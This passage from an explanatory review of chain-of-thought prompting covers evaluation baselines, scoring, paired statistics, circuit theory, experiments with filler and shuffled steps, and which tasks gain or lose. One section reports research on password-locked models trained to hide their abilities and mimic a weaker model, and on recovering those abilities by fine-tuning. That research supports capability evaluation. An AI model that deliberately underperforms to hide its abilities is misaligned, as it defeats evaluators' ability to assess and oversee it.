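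They also did not cut the replies short after the opening. Some models reasoned inside the box, and others gave an answer, reasoned, and then gave a second answer. A forced baseline therefore needs both an opening and a tight token limit, and even then it does not perfectly isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Setting up a comparison

The right baseline depends on how the model will be used. If a service will ask for only the final answer, the evaluator should measure gains against a prompt that uses the service's exact wording. The forced baseline suits a service that will cut off answers in the same way, or a researcher who wants the direct answer to contain as little written reasoning as possible.

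Ariel and colleagues considered a team whose budget covers chain-of-thought for only one in three of its models, and calculated how much it loses by using the wrong baseline to pick the models that gain most. If the team will run its models with a request for the answer but picks them by forced gains, it loses 13.08 points per chosen model on MATH-500 compared with picking by requested gains. The best possible third gained 56.01 points. The opposite mistake loses between 2.4 and 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks. A team that has only forced gains can apply the correction, and about 50 questions are enough to estimate w on mathematics. If the team does not yet know how it will run the models, it can use each baseline for half of its trial questions.

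An evaluator also has to decide how much to trust a score from a single prompt template. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering. Across 53 tasks, the best of ten formats typically beat the worst by 7.5 points, and two equivalent formats differed by 76 points in one case with LLaMA-2-13B. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats.

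Sclar and colleagues tested old models, and part of the variation they found may have come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven newer models the same questions in 12 templates. On a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when software compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, a method Sclar and colleagues had also used. When the model wrote out an answer and another language model judged it, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. A carefully written program for comparing mathematical answers gave similarly stable results.

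Individual answers can change even when averages stay stable. Human raters checked replies to samples of 50 questions, and only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates. The best template may also differ from model to model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which trains models on varied templates, found that models shared the same best single template on only about 30% of datasets.

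Ariel and colleagues found that two random templates under the same baseline put 92–96% of model pairs in the same order, so phrasing mattered less than the baseline. It is still worth using several templates, with the same ones for the direct and the chain-of-thought answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that uncertainty from the choice of prompt does not shrink as the test grows, so adding questions is no substitute for using several templates.

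**Scoring.** Errors in reading the answers distort the measured gain most when they affect one condition more than the other. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the six further models that Ariel and colleagues tested, usually did not box its answers when asked for a bare answer on GSM8K. Its accuracy on those replies was 11.4% with a scorer that accepted only boxed answers and 40.2% with one that also accepted a plain number. The measured gain from chain-of-thought was 85.4 points with the strict scorer and 56.8 with the lenient one.

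*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found a similar problem in a study of how models respond to different follow-up prompts about things that do not exist. Automatic scoring showed a 9.3-point difference between a neutral prompt and one that expressed certainty. When a language model rated the same replies, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been zero. A check of the scorer therefore has to sample replies from each condition separately, because a scorer with a low overall error rate can still favor one condition.

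**Pairing.** Both conditions use the same questions, and the analysis should take advantage of that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference on each question first and then the uncertainty of the average difference. For question i, let dᵢ be 1 if only the chain-of-thought answer is right, −1 if only the direct answer is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of the dᵢ over n questions is the gain, and its standard error is

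SE = √(variance of the dᵢ / n).

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 × SE.

Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly without steps and 375 with them, a gain of 5 points. If the steps fixed 60 answers and spoiled 35, the variance of the per-question differences is about 0.188 and the standard error of the gain is 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give an interval from −0.5 to 10.5, which would not rule out that the prompt had no effect. The counts of 60 and 35 are also worth reporting, because the same gain could come from 25 fixed answers and none spoiled.

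Averaging several answers to the same question, from different templates or random samples, reduces the noise further. These answers do not count as new questions, so the evaluator should average them within each question before computing the standard error. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the smallest detectable difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model solves about half the problems, an unpaired test at the usual 5% level requires a difference of 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

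**Reporting.** A report of a gain should describe how the evaluator obtained the direct answer and give w, which requires only counting tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other details that a benchmark result needs, including the token limit and what happens when a reply reaches it, the rule for extracting answers, the prompt, the decoding settings and the exact version of the model. It treats a score as a product of the whole measuring procedure, so a reader who lacks one of these details may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects the model or the procedure.

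### Why a prompted score is a lower bound

Even a careful measurement shows only what a model does with the prompts someone tried. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. They define a model as possessing an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. Although a high score can show that a model has an ability, a low score cannot show that it lacks one, because a better prompt may exist.

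To study such cases, they trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so they knew what abilities each model was hiding. One was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek programming model that wrote code like a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. Anyone who tested it with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it could hardly program.

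Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of it. A multiple-choice knowledge test required a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on solutions from a weaker model recovered less, however many they used. Reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to check answers, worked well for programming but poorly for mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

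One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights, and ordinary prompting had failed to bring it out. The experiment does not show how often this happens in models that were never locked. The researchers hid the abilities on purpose, using a simple method that may be easier to undo than natural failures. They also did not test how much of the ability determined prompting could have recovered. In a small test with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

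Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, a complication that prompting mostly avoids. When an ordinary model scores higher after fine-tuning, the gain may come from a hidden ability, a newly learned one, or both. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for telling these apart, but evaluators do not yet have a routine test.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Predicting how a prompt will perform on everyday questions requires its average accuracy, which takes many questions to measure, while judging whether a model could do something dangerous requires the upper limit of its ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that a small number of attempts can be enough to find that limit, with people stepping in to clear obstacles unrelated to the ability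 being tested. It also warns that benchmarks can overstate what models can do, because developers can train for any task that is precise enough to score. A benchmark score is a lower bound on what the model could achieve on questions of that kind, but the model may be less useful on other tasks than the score suggests.

Each accuracy is a lower bound, but the difference between them is not a lower bound on the gain from chain-of-thought. A better prompt for the direct answer would reduce the gain, and a better prompt for the steps would increase it.

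## Why written steps can change the answer

Written steps could improve an answer in several ways. They let a model build one result on another more times than its layers allow in a single pass. They can turn an unfamiliar question into several familiar ones. The steps may also contain words and numbers that point to the answer regardless of their order. These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when someone lengthens the problem, scrambles the steps or replaces them with dots.

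### Feeding results back into the model

In a Transformer, a result from one layer is available only to the layers above it, so the fixed number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another in one pass. A longer question gives the model more to process in parallel but no extra layers. When the model writes a result down, the text goes back in at the bottom layer, so every layer can use it in the next pass.

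Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time:

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |

A model that writes out the row after each swap has to make only one swap at a time, on a row that is already in the text. In principle, this works as well for four thousand swaps as for four. A model that has to answer immediately must find the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers. Counting the swaps is not enough, because their order also matters. The same four swaps in reverse order give D E B C A. In Wei and colleagues' coin task, by contrast, the model only needs to know whether the number of flips is odd or even.

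The layers could take a shortcut by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the series while the number of layers stays the same, so this method would also fail on a long enough series.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that no better shortcut exists if a standard conjecture about circuits is true. The conjecture concerns two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. For a problem in TC⁰, a circuit with a fixed number of layers is enough however long the input, provided that each gate can read any number of inputs and take a majority vote among them. Earlier work had placed a single pass of a Transformer in this class. For a problem in NC¹, each gate reads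 only two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the rounds of pairing do. (In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input.)

Researchers conjecture that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. Barrington proved in 1986 that a simple translation turns any problem in NC¹ into one about a long series of rearrangements of five objects, such as cups. If a model with a fixed number of layers could track the cups, it could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be identical.

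### How much a longer chain adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a Transformer can solve when the number of tokens it writes before answering depends on the length of the input, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a Transformer could solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need a working memory of about log n |
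| About n | Everything that a finite-state machine can, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

They knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. For the cups, the chain has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of swaps.

In a related result, Li and colleagues proved that a Transformer writing T tokens can imitate any circuit of T gates by computing one gate per token. At each step, it looks up the two values the next gate needs, either in the input or among the tokens already written, and writes the gate's output.

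These theorems rest on assumptions about the model. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the numbers inside it grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Their results about what a chain makes possible also assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how each layer rescales its inputs. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed but allow a different network for each input length. Both papers show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The limits apply to inputs of growing length, so they do not establish how long an input has to be before a particular model fails.

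Experiments with small models suggest that the answer can depend on what the written steps contain. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding the combined effect of a series of moves, each of which rearranged five objects. Each move was one of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that learned to write the running result after every move got every answer right, for series of up to 128 moves. Replacing the finished steps with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among the 60 possibilities.

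They also trained models to predict the running result at every move without reading it back. A model with two layers followed about the first 8 moves correctly, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight about 110. Li and colleagues ran a similar test to rule out another explanation, that training on written steps helps only because each example contains more correct answers to learn from. Models that learned the intermediate results but could not read them back still did not solve the task well.

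There is also evidence that larger language models use their steps in this way. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) studied multi-step arithmetic with probes, small classifiers that try to read a value from a model's internal activations. It found that the probes' accuracy for each intermediate value rose a few tokens before the model wrote that value. This suggests that the models computed the values as they wrote the steps, rather than all at once when they read the question.

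The theorems explain less about everyday questions. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters the rearrangement puzzle in words. The largest got 62% right after four moves and 29% after eight when it could reason first, but no model exceeded 3% without a written chain. One pass should easily be enough for four moves, since a small four-layer model had learned to follow about 30. The Qwen3 models also did just as badly without a chain on two related puzzles that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Their failures therefore reflect what they had learned to do in one pass more than what their layers could do in principle. The same is probably true of failures on GSM8K problems, which are also short.

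### Turning one hard question into familiar ones

Even a model with enough layers to answer a question directly may fail if its training contained few questions like it. Written steps can help by replacing that question with several that the model has learned to answer. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 7 × 26. Suppose a model has learned only to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add. It has never seen a product like this one, but it can compute 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

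Zhang and colleagues show that the expected error of a chain is at most the sum of two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last question if all the earlier steps were right. This part is small when the steps lead to questions like those in the training data, which is why written steps can help. The second is the extra error from following wrong steps. For instance, if the model writes 7 × 2 = 15, multiplying by 10 gives 150 and the final answer is 192, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 10.

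How fast such errors grow depends on two numbers. The first, φ, measures how much the model's answer can change when its question changes a little. The second, δ, measures how much the next question can change when the earlier questions and answers do. Let r = φ × δ. If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, the bound on the cost of a chain with K steps is proportional to

1 + r + r² + … + rᴷ⁻².

For a chain of ten steps, this sum is about 2 when r is 0.5, 9 when r is 1, and 511 when r is 2. Errors therefore stay bounded when r is below 1, grow linearly with the number of steps when r is 1, and grow exponentially when r is above 1. In the remaining case, where φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, errors can grow exponentially even if r is below 1, because the rule for forming the next question magnifies earlier mistakes.

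These are worst cases, so an actual chain may do much better. But if the model's answers, the rule for choosing the next question, or the measure of error can jump after a tiny change, the bound no longer holds, and the error can be arbitrarily large even if each of the model's answers is very close to the correct one. Zhang and colleagues also assume a fixed number of steps, a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, and a known way of splitting the problem. In practice the model often has to find the split itself, which was the hardest part of many GSM8K problems in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

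Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, consider a different case, where the model has to learn the steps from examples in the prompt. They treat reasoning as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one and a partly random rule. Direct examples show only the start and the end, while chain-of-thought examples also show every state in between. In their analysis, the language model counts what followed each state in the examples and picks the most frequent outcome.

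If all T steps in a chain-of-thought example follow the same rule, the example shows that rule T times, and the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If every step follows a different rule, each example shows each rule only once, and the theory doesn't guarantee a saving. Chain-of-thought may even need more examples than direct answering, because the model has to get several rules right.

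The randomness of the steps also matters. Suppose there are two possible states, and each step leads to the right one 80% of the time, a lead of 60 points over the wrong one. After two steps, the process ends in the right state if both steps went right or both went wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so the lead shrinks to 36 points. The number of observations needed grows with one over the square of the lead, so learning from the end states alone takes about 2.8 times as many observations as learning from single steps. More noise therefore usually makes chain-of-thought more useful relative to direct answering. Exceptions can occur when the steps differ, because one step may be less clear-cut than the whole process.

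Tests with language models agreed with the main prediction. One test used questions such as "What is the third-largest city in the second-largest state?", where each ranking could be by population or by area. Chain-of-thought helped more when both rankings used the same criterion. It also helped more in a two-step addition task when both steps added the same number. In a synthetic task with different rules at each step, it usually still helped, but less, and with some numbers of examples it did no better than direct answering. These tests had only two steps, so they do not show whether the saving keeps growing with longer chains. The account also does little to explain zero-shot prompts, where the model has to know the rules already.

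### Replacing the steps with something else

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether written steps help only by giving the model more tokens to process. If so, meaningless tokens should help too. In one version of their few-shot prompt, they replaced the steps in the worked examples with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. On GSM8K, the models did about as well with the dots as with no steps.

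Another version showed only an equation before the answer. This helped with problems of one or two steps, where the equation follows easily from the question, but not much on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues concluded that the models could not translate the harder questions into equations without first reasoning in sentences. The steps also don't seem to help simply by prompting the model to use relevant knowledge, since they barely improved accuracy when they came after the answer.

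The failure of the dots fits the account of serial computation. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it carries no result back to the bottom layer. But each dot gives the model another position to compute at, which could help if a problem divides into independent parts.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman designed a task of this kind for *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). The model gets a list of numbers and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries and counting ten as zero. Among 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The model can add up all the pairs at once, then check whether a third number completes any of them. If there are dots between the question and the answer, the model can process one pair at each dot.

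A small Transformer of 34 million parameters learned to solve this task perfectly with dots. Without them, its accuracy stayed low even after training for five times as long. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions laid out as independent sums. Training on ordinary chains, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, did not work. This may be why commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common tests. Pfau and colleagues also note that filler keeps a model within TC⁰, so if the conjecture holds, no polynomial number of dots would be enough for the cups problem.

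Some newer models benefit a little from filler without such special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task called two-fact addition, and a count of 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On another two-step task, which asks for the position of a letter, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, which it cannot do before reading it.

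Filler is still a poor substitute for a full chain. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chains of four reasoning models with filler and made them answer immediately, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME. The content of the steps mattered, not just their length.

### Scrambling the finished steps

Researchers have tested which parts of that content matter by letting a model write its steps, changing the text, and then asking for the answer. Wang and Wei (2026) did this with several Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* They shuffled the sentences, all the words, or pieces a few words long. The table shows results for one of their eight combinations of models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems with open answers.

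| Text before the answer | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Three-word pieces shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Five-word pieces shuffled | 81.3% | 65.7% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original steps | 84.2% | 72.3% |

The order of the sentences hardly mattered. Even in shuffled order, the words added about 20 points on MMLU-Pro, and keeping them in groups of three closed more than half of the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. Mathematics often required slightly longer groups, probably because an expression such as "96 ÷ 16 = 6" loses its meaning when cut in the wrong place.

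Wang and Wei conclude that steps help mainly through the words they contain and which words are next to each other. They ruled out some simpler explanations on the multiple-choice tests. Removing sentences that announced the answer made little or no difference, so the models were not just copying a conclusion. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. When the researchers shuffled the question instead of the steps, the models needed much longer intact pieces to interpret it.

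The presence of the answer in the chain matters more in mathematics, where the model has no list of options to choose from. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, changed the chains of GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME. The model got 91.3% right with the original chains, 73.3% with every occurrence of the correct answer hidden, zero with all digits hidden, and 96.0% with all letters hidden. It did no worse when the false statement "Thus answer: 123." was added three times as often as the correct answer appeared, so it was not simply choosing the most frequent candidate.

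He et al. cut chains short and found a similar link between accuracy and whether the chain already contained the answer. Given the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, and 38.3% of those halves already contained the correct answer. Given the first three quarters, it solved 60.0%, and 68.3% of the shortened chains contained the correct answer.

Shuffling lines made almost no difference on the AIME for any of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested. The researchers report losses below half a point in all their subjects, but their programming results show losses of about 2 to 10 points. Shuffling individual tokens did far more damage. Two of the models fell close to zero on the AIME and the third fell to 16.3%, presumably because shuffling tokens breaks up many words and numbers.

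An experiment of this kind has to prevent the model from solving the problem again. Chen and colleagues compared models that could continue freely with models whose reply had to go on from "Thus, the answer is". With the original chain, this made almost no difference on the 2025 AIME. With no chain at all, it made a large one:

| Model | Original chain, forced answer | No chain, free to continue | No chain, forced answer |
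|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 46.3% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 solved nearly half the problems without its earlier chain because it could reason again in its reply. It solved none when it had to answer immediately without the chain. An experimenter who let the model reason in its reply might therefore wrongly conclude that the missing chain had contributed only about half of its accuracy. The same problem affects the direct answers used as a baseline for chain-of-thought.

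Even with a forced answer, shuffling the sentences of a finished chain tests only how a model reads it. The model worked through the problem in order when it wrote the chain, and its results are still in the text after the shuffle. If a model has tracked the cups row by row and labelled the last row as final, a reader can find that row anywhere in the list, but the model still had to produce the rows in order.

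Chen and colleagues suggest that models might generate their steps in parallel, since the order makes so little difference when a model reads them, but they acknowledge that they tested only reading. A proof by He and colleagues shows that parallel generation cannot work for every task. If a model is more accurate on some task than any circuit of fixed depth, then no such circuit can produce chains that closely match the model's own. For the cups, under the same conjecture, the number of rounds in which tokens build on earlier ones must grow with the number of swaps. The sums in the task of Pfau and colleagues are independent, so a model could write them all at once.

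## Which tasks gain and which lose

If written steps help mainly by carrying intermediate results forward, they should help most with questions that need such results, and little when a model only has to recall a fact or make a single judgement. Two studies, from 2024 and 2026, largely support this. Steps also make some answers worse, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

### Gains in mathematics and logic

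*To CoT or not to CoT?* combines a survey of published results with new experiments. The researchers searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. In all other categories combined, accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

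Some tasks in those other categories gained much more, but many of them contained a hidden calculation or deduction. For example, one BIG-Bench Hard task is classed as spatial reasoning, but the model mostly has to count the steps someone takes.

The researchers also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. They report that the direct answers began within the first 60 characters of the reply, which left little room for unrequested reasoning.

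| Type of task | Direct answer | With steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 points |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 points |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 points |
| Informal reasoning about texts | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 points |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 points |

The figure for mathematics is probably too low, because one of the four datasets it averages is GPQA, on which every model scored between 18% and 28% with or without steps. Those scores are close to guessing, so they can't be used to measure the effect of steps. Without GPQA, the average gain is about 37 points.

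The last three rows of the table cover 13 datasets and 182 combinations of model and dataset. Step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of these combinations. Of those gains, 26 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Many of the others came from StrategyQA and MuSR, whose questions are meant to require several steps of reasoning.

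A small average change can hide large differences between models. In BiGGen Bench, models write free-form answers and another model grades them. When the prompt asked for a plan before the answer, the share of answers with a good grade rose from 79.3% to 91.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell from 69.9% to 46.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.

### What an equals sign predicts

An equals sign in the question or the model's written steps was the best predictor the researchers found of which MMLU questions benefit from step-by-step reasoning. About one question in ten met this condition. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, these questions accounted for 1.8 points of the 1.9-point overall gain. That works out to a gain of about 17 points on questions with an equals sign and 0.1 on the rest.

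Other models showed a weaker pattern. The share of the MMLU gain that came from questions with an equals sign ranged from 10% to 100%, with a median of about 62%. The pattern was more consistent on MMLU-Pro, where these questions made up about 40% of the total and supplied between 51% and 98% of the gain. For GPT-4o, they supplied 17.1 points of the 17.7-point gain.

A user cannot fully apply this test in advance, because the equals sign may appear only in the model's steps. A question's subject is not a reliable substitute. Steps raised the same Llama model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro's business questions from 44.0% to 67.8%, because many of those questions involve calculations. For questions without mathematics, the researchers found nothing that predicted when steps would help.

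### Planning a solution and carrying it out

In a mathematics problem, a chain-of-thought works out what to calculate and does the calculation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* tested these steps separately. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says that there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the calculation gives 40.

The model first wrote its plan as a short Python program or, for logic problems, as a set of formal statements. It then answered immediately or worked through the plan in steps. In a third version, a solver (the Python interpreter or an automatic theorem prover) carried out the plan. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and ContextHub and FOLIO contain logic problems in ordinary language. The ContextHub figures are for its easier deductive problems.

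| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

Having a plan added only about three points on each test. In mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from carrying out the plan in writing, which fits the idea that written steps help by storing intermediate results.

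A solver carries out hard calculations more reliably than chain-of-thought. It beat chain-of-thought by 20 points on GSM8K-Hard and 24 on ContextHub. It had no advantage on GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy enough for the model, or on FOLIO, where the problems were hard to translate into formal statements. On FOLIO, the theorem prover could not run 17% of this model's translations, or 47% of those by the much smaller Mistral 7B, and the researchers replaced the missing answers with random guesses. A solver is therefore a good choice when the model can state the problem precisely but might make mistakes solving it.

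### Gains by number of steps

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested whether the gain depends on how many operations must be done in sequence. Kurtulush publicly registered the hypotheses before collecting most of the data but after seeing one model's accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU. The study covered three small or medium-sized models and five benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (programming problems). On most benchmarks, direct answers were limited to 32 or 64 tokens. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

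| Benchmark | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

Kurtulush then sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in their solutions. The larger Qwen model's direct answers were 54% correct on problems with up to three calculations, 18% with four to six, and 7% with seven or more. With written steps, accuracy stayed between 91% and 98%. Only 14 problems had seven or more calculations, but accuracy on MATH showed a similar pattern. Even GSM8K problems with a single calculation gained 44 points from written steps.

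The models might have memorised some GSM8K answers, so Kurtulush repeated the test on a version with different names and numbers. The gains were still 60 to 65 points.

Kurtulush had also predicted that steps would make no difference or do harm on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where most questions need little calculation. No model lost accuracy on either test. Direct answers were already 82% to 95% correct on ARC-Challenge, which left little room for a gain. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training. These results therefore provide little evidence about how steps affect accuracy on new, difficult questions that need no calculation.

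The smaller Qwen model's loss of 28.7 points on HumanEval has no known cause. Direct answers on HumanEval were allowed up to 256 tokens, because a program does not fit in 32, so the test compared writing code immediately with explaining it first. Kurtulush's breakdown of HumanEval by depth does not help explain the loss, because it conflicts with the main results. It implies that the larger Qwen model got about 16% right without steps, while the main results give 62%.

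All three models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the gains may differ in size for stronger models, which can do more of the calculation without writing it down. Problems with more calculations may also be harder in other ways, and the chain-of-thought condition allowed far more tokens. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of storing results from that of extra computation.

### Tasks where thinking also hurts people

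People sometimes do worse at a task when they think it through in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this finding in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* to look for tasks on which chain-of-thought would hurt models. Testing every use of a model is impractical, but they reasoned that people and models might fail in similar ways on tasks with the same structure.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues tested language models on six kinds of task from psychology experiments in which deliberation makes people less accurate. Chain-of-thought significantly lowered the models' accuracy on three of them: implicit statistical learning, visual recognition, and classifying things by patterns that have exceptions.

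Implicit statistical learning means picking up a pattern from examples without being able to state it. In the classic experiment, people study strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, called an artificial grammar, and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They often do better than chance but cannot say what the rules are. A model that has to write out its reasoning may settle on a simple rule it can state, even if answering directly would have been more accurate. This would plausibly explain a drop in accuracy, but the drop alone does not establish it.

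The comparison with people was less useful for the other three tasks, which showed no consistent loss. People and models have different limits: a person who stops to think may forget some of the details, for example, while a model can still read them in its input. If deliberation hurts people on a task, that is a reason to test the prompt on a model, but not enough to predict the result.

Reasoning models can have similar problems. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer deliberation to failures on questions about what other people know or believe.

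### Losses in following instructions

Asking a model to reason step by step can also make it worse at following the other instructions in a prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured this on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. ComplexBench has 1,150 longer instructions whose requirements depend on one another. The models reasoned before answering, and only the answer counted.

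Accuracy fell for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench. On IFEval, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

Li and colleagues read through the answers and found that reasoning step by step helped with some requirements and hurt with others. Models that reasoned first were better at producing valid JSON (a structured data format) and at using a rare letter a set number of times. But they more often exceeded word limits, used capitals in a text that had to be all lowercase, or added an explanation that the user had ruled out. Many of the answers that broke these rules had good content.

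Li and colleagues say that the loss might be at least partly due to a change in attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. When the models reasoned first, they gave less attention to the words that stated the requirements while writing their answers. This shows that lower attention and the loss occur together, but to show that one causes the other, the researchers would have had to restore the attention and see whether the loss disappeared.

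They also tried several remedies. In one, the model reviewed and corrected its own reasoning and answer. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's IFEval score from 79.5% to 87.6%, slightly above the 86.5% it scored without step-by-step reasoning, but it made the smallest Llama model worse. In another, a separately trained classifier decided for each prompt whether the model should reason. The classifier recovered much of the loss, but 10 of the 13 models tested scored higher on IFEval when they never reasoned. On ComplexBench, using the classifier and never reasoning usually gave scores within a point of each other.

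### Biased and harmful answers

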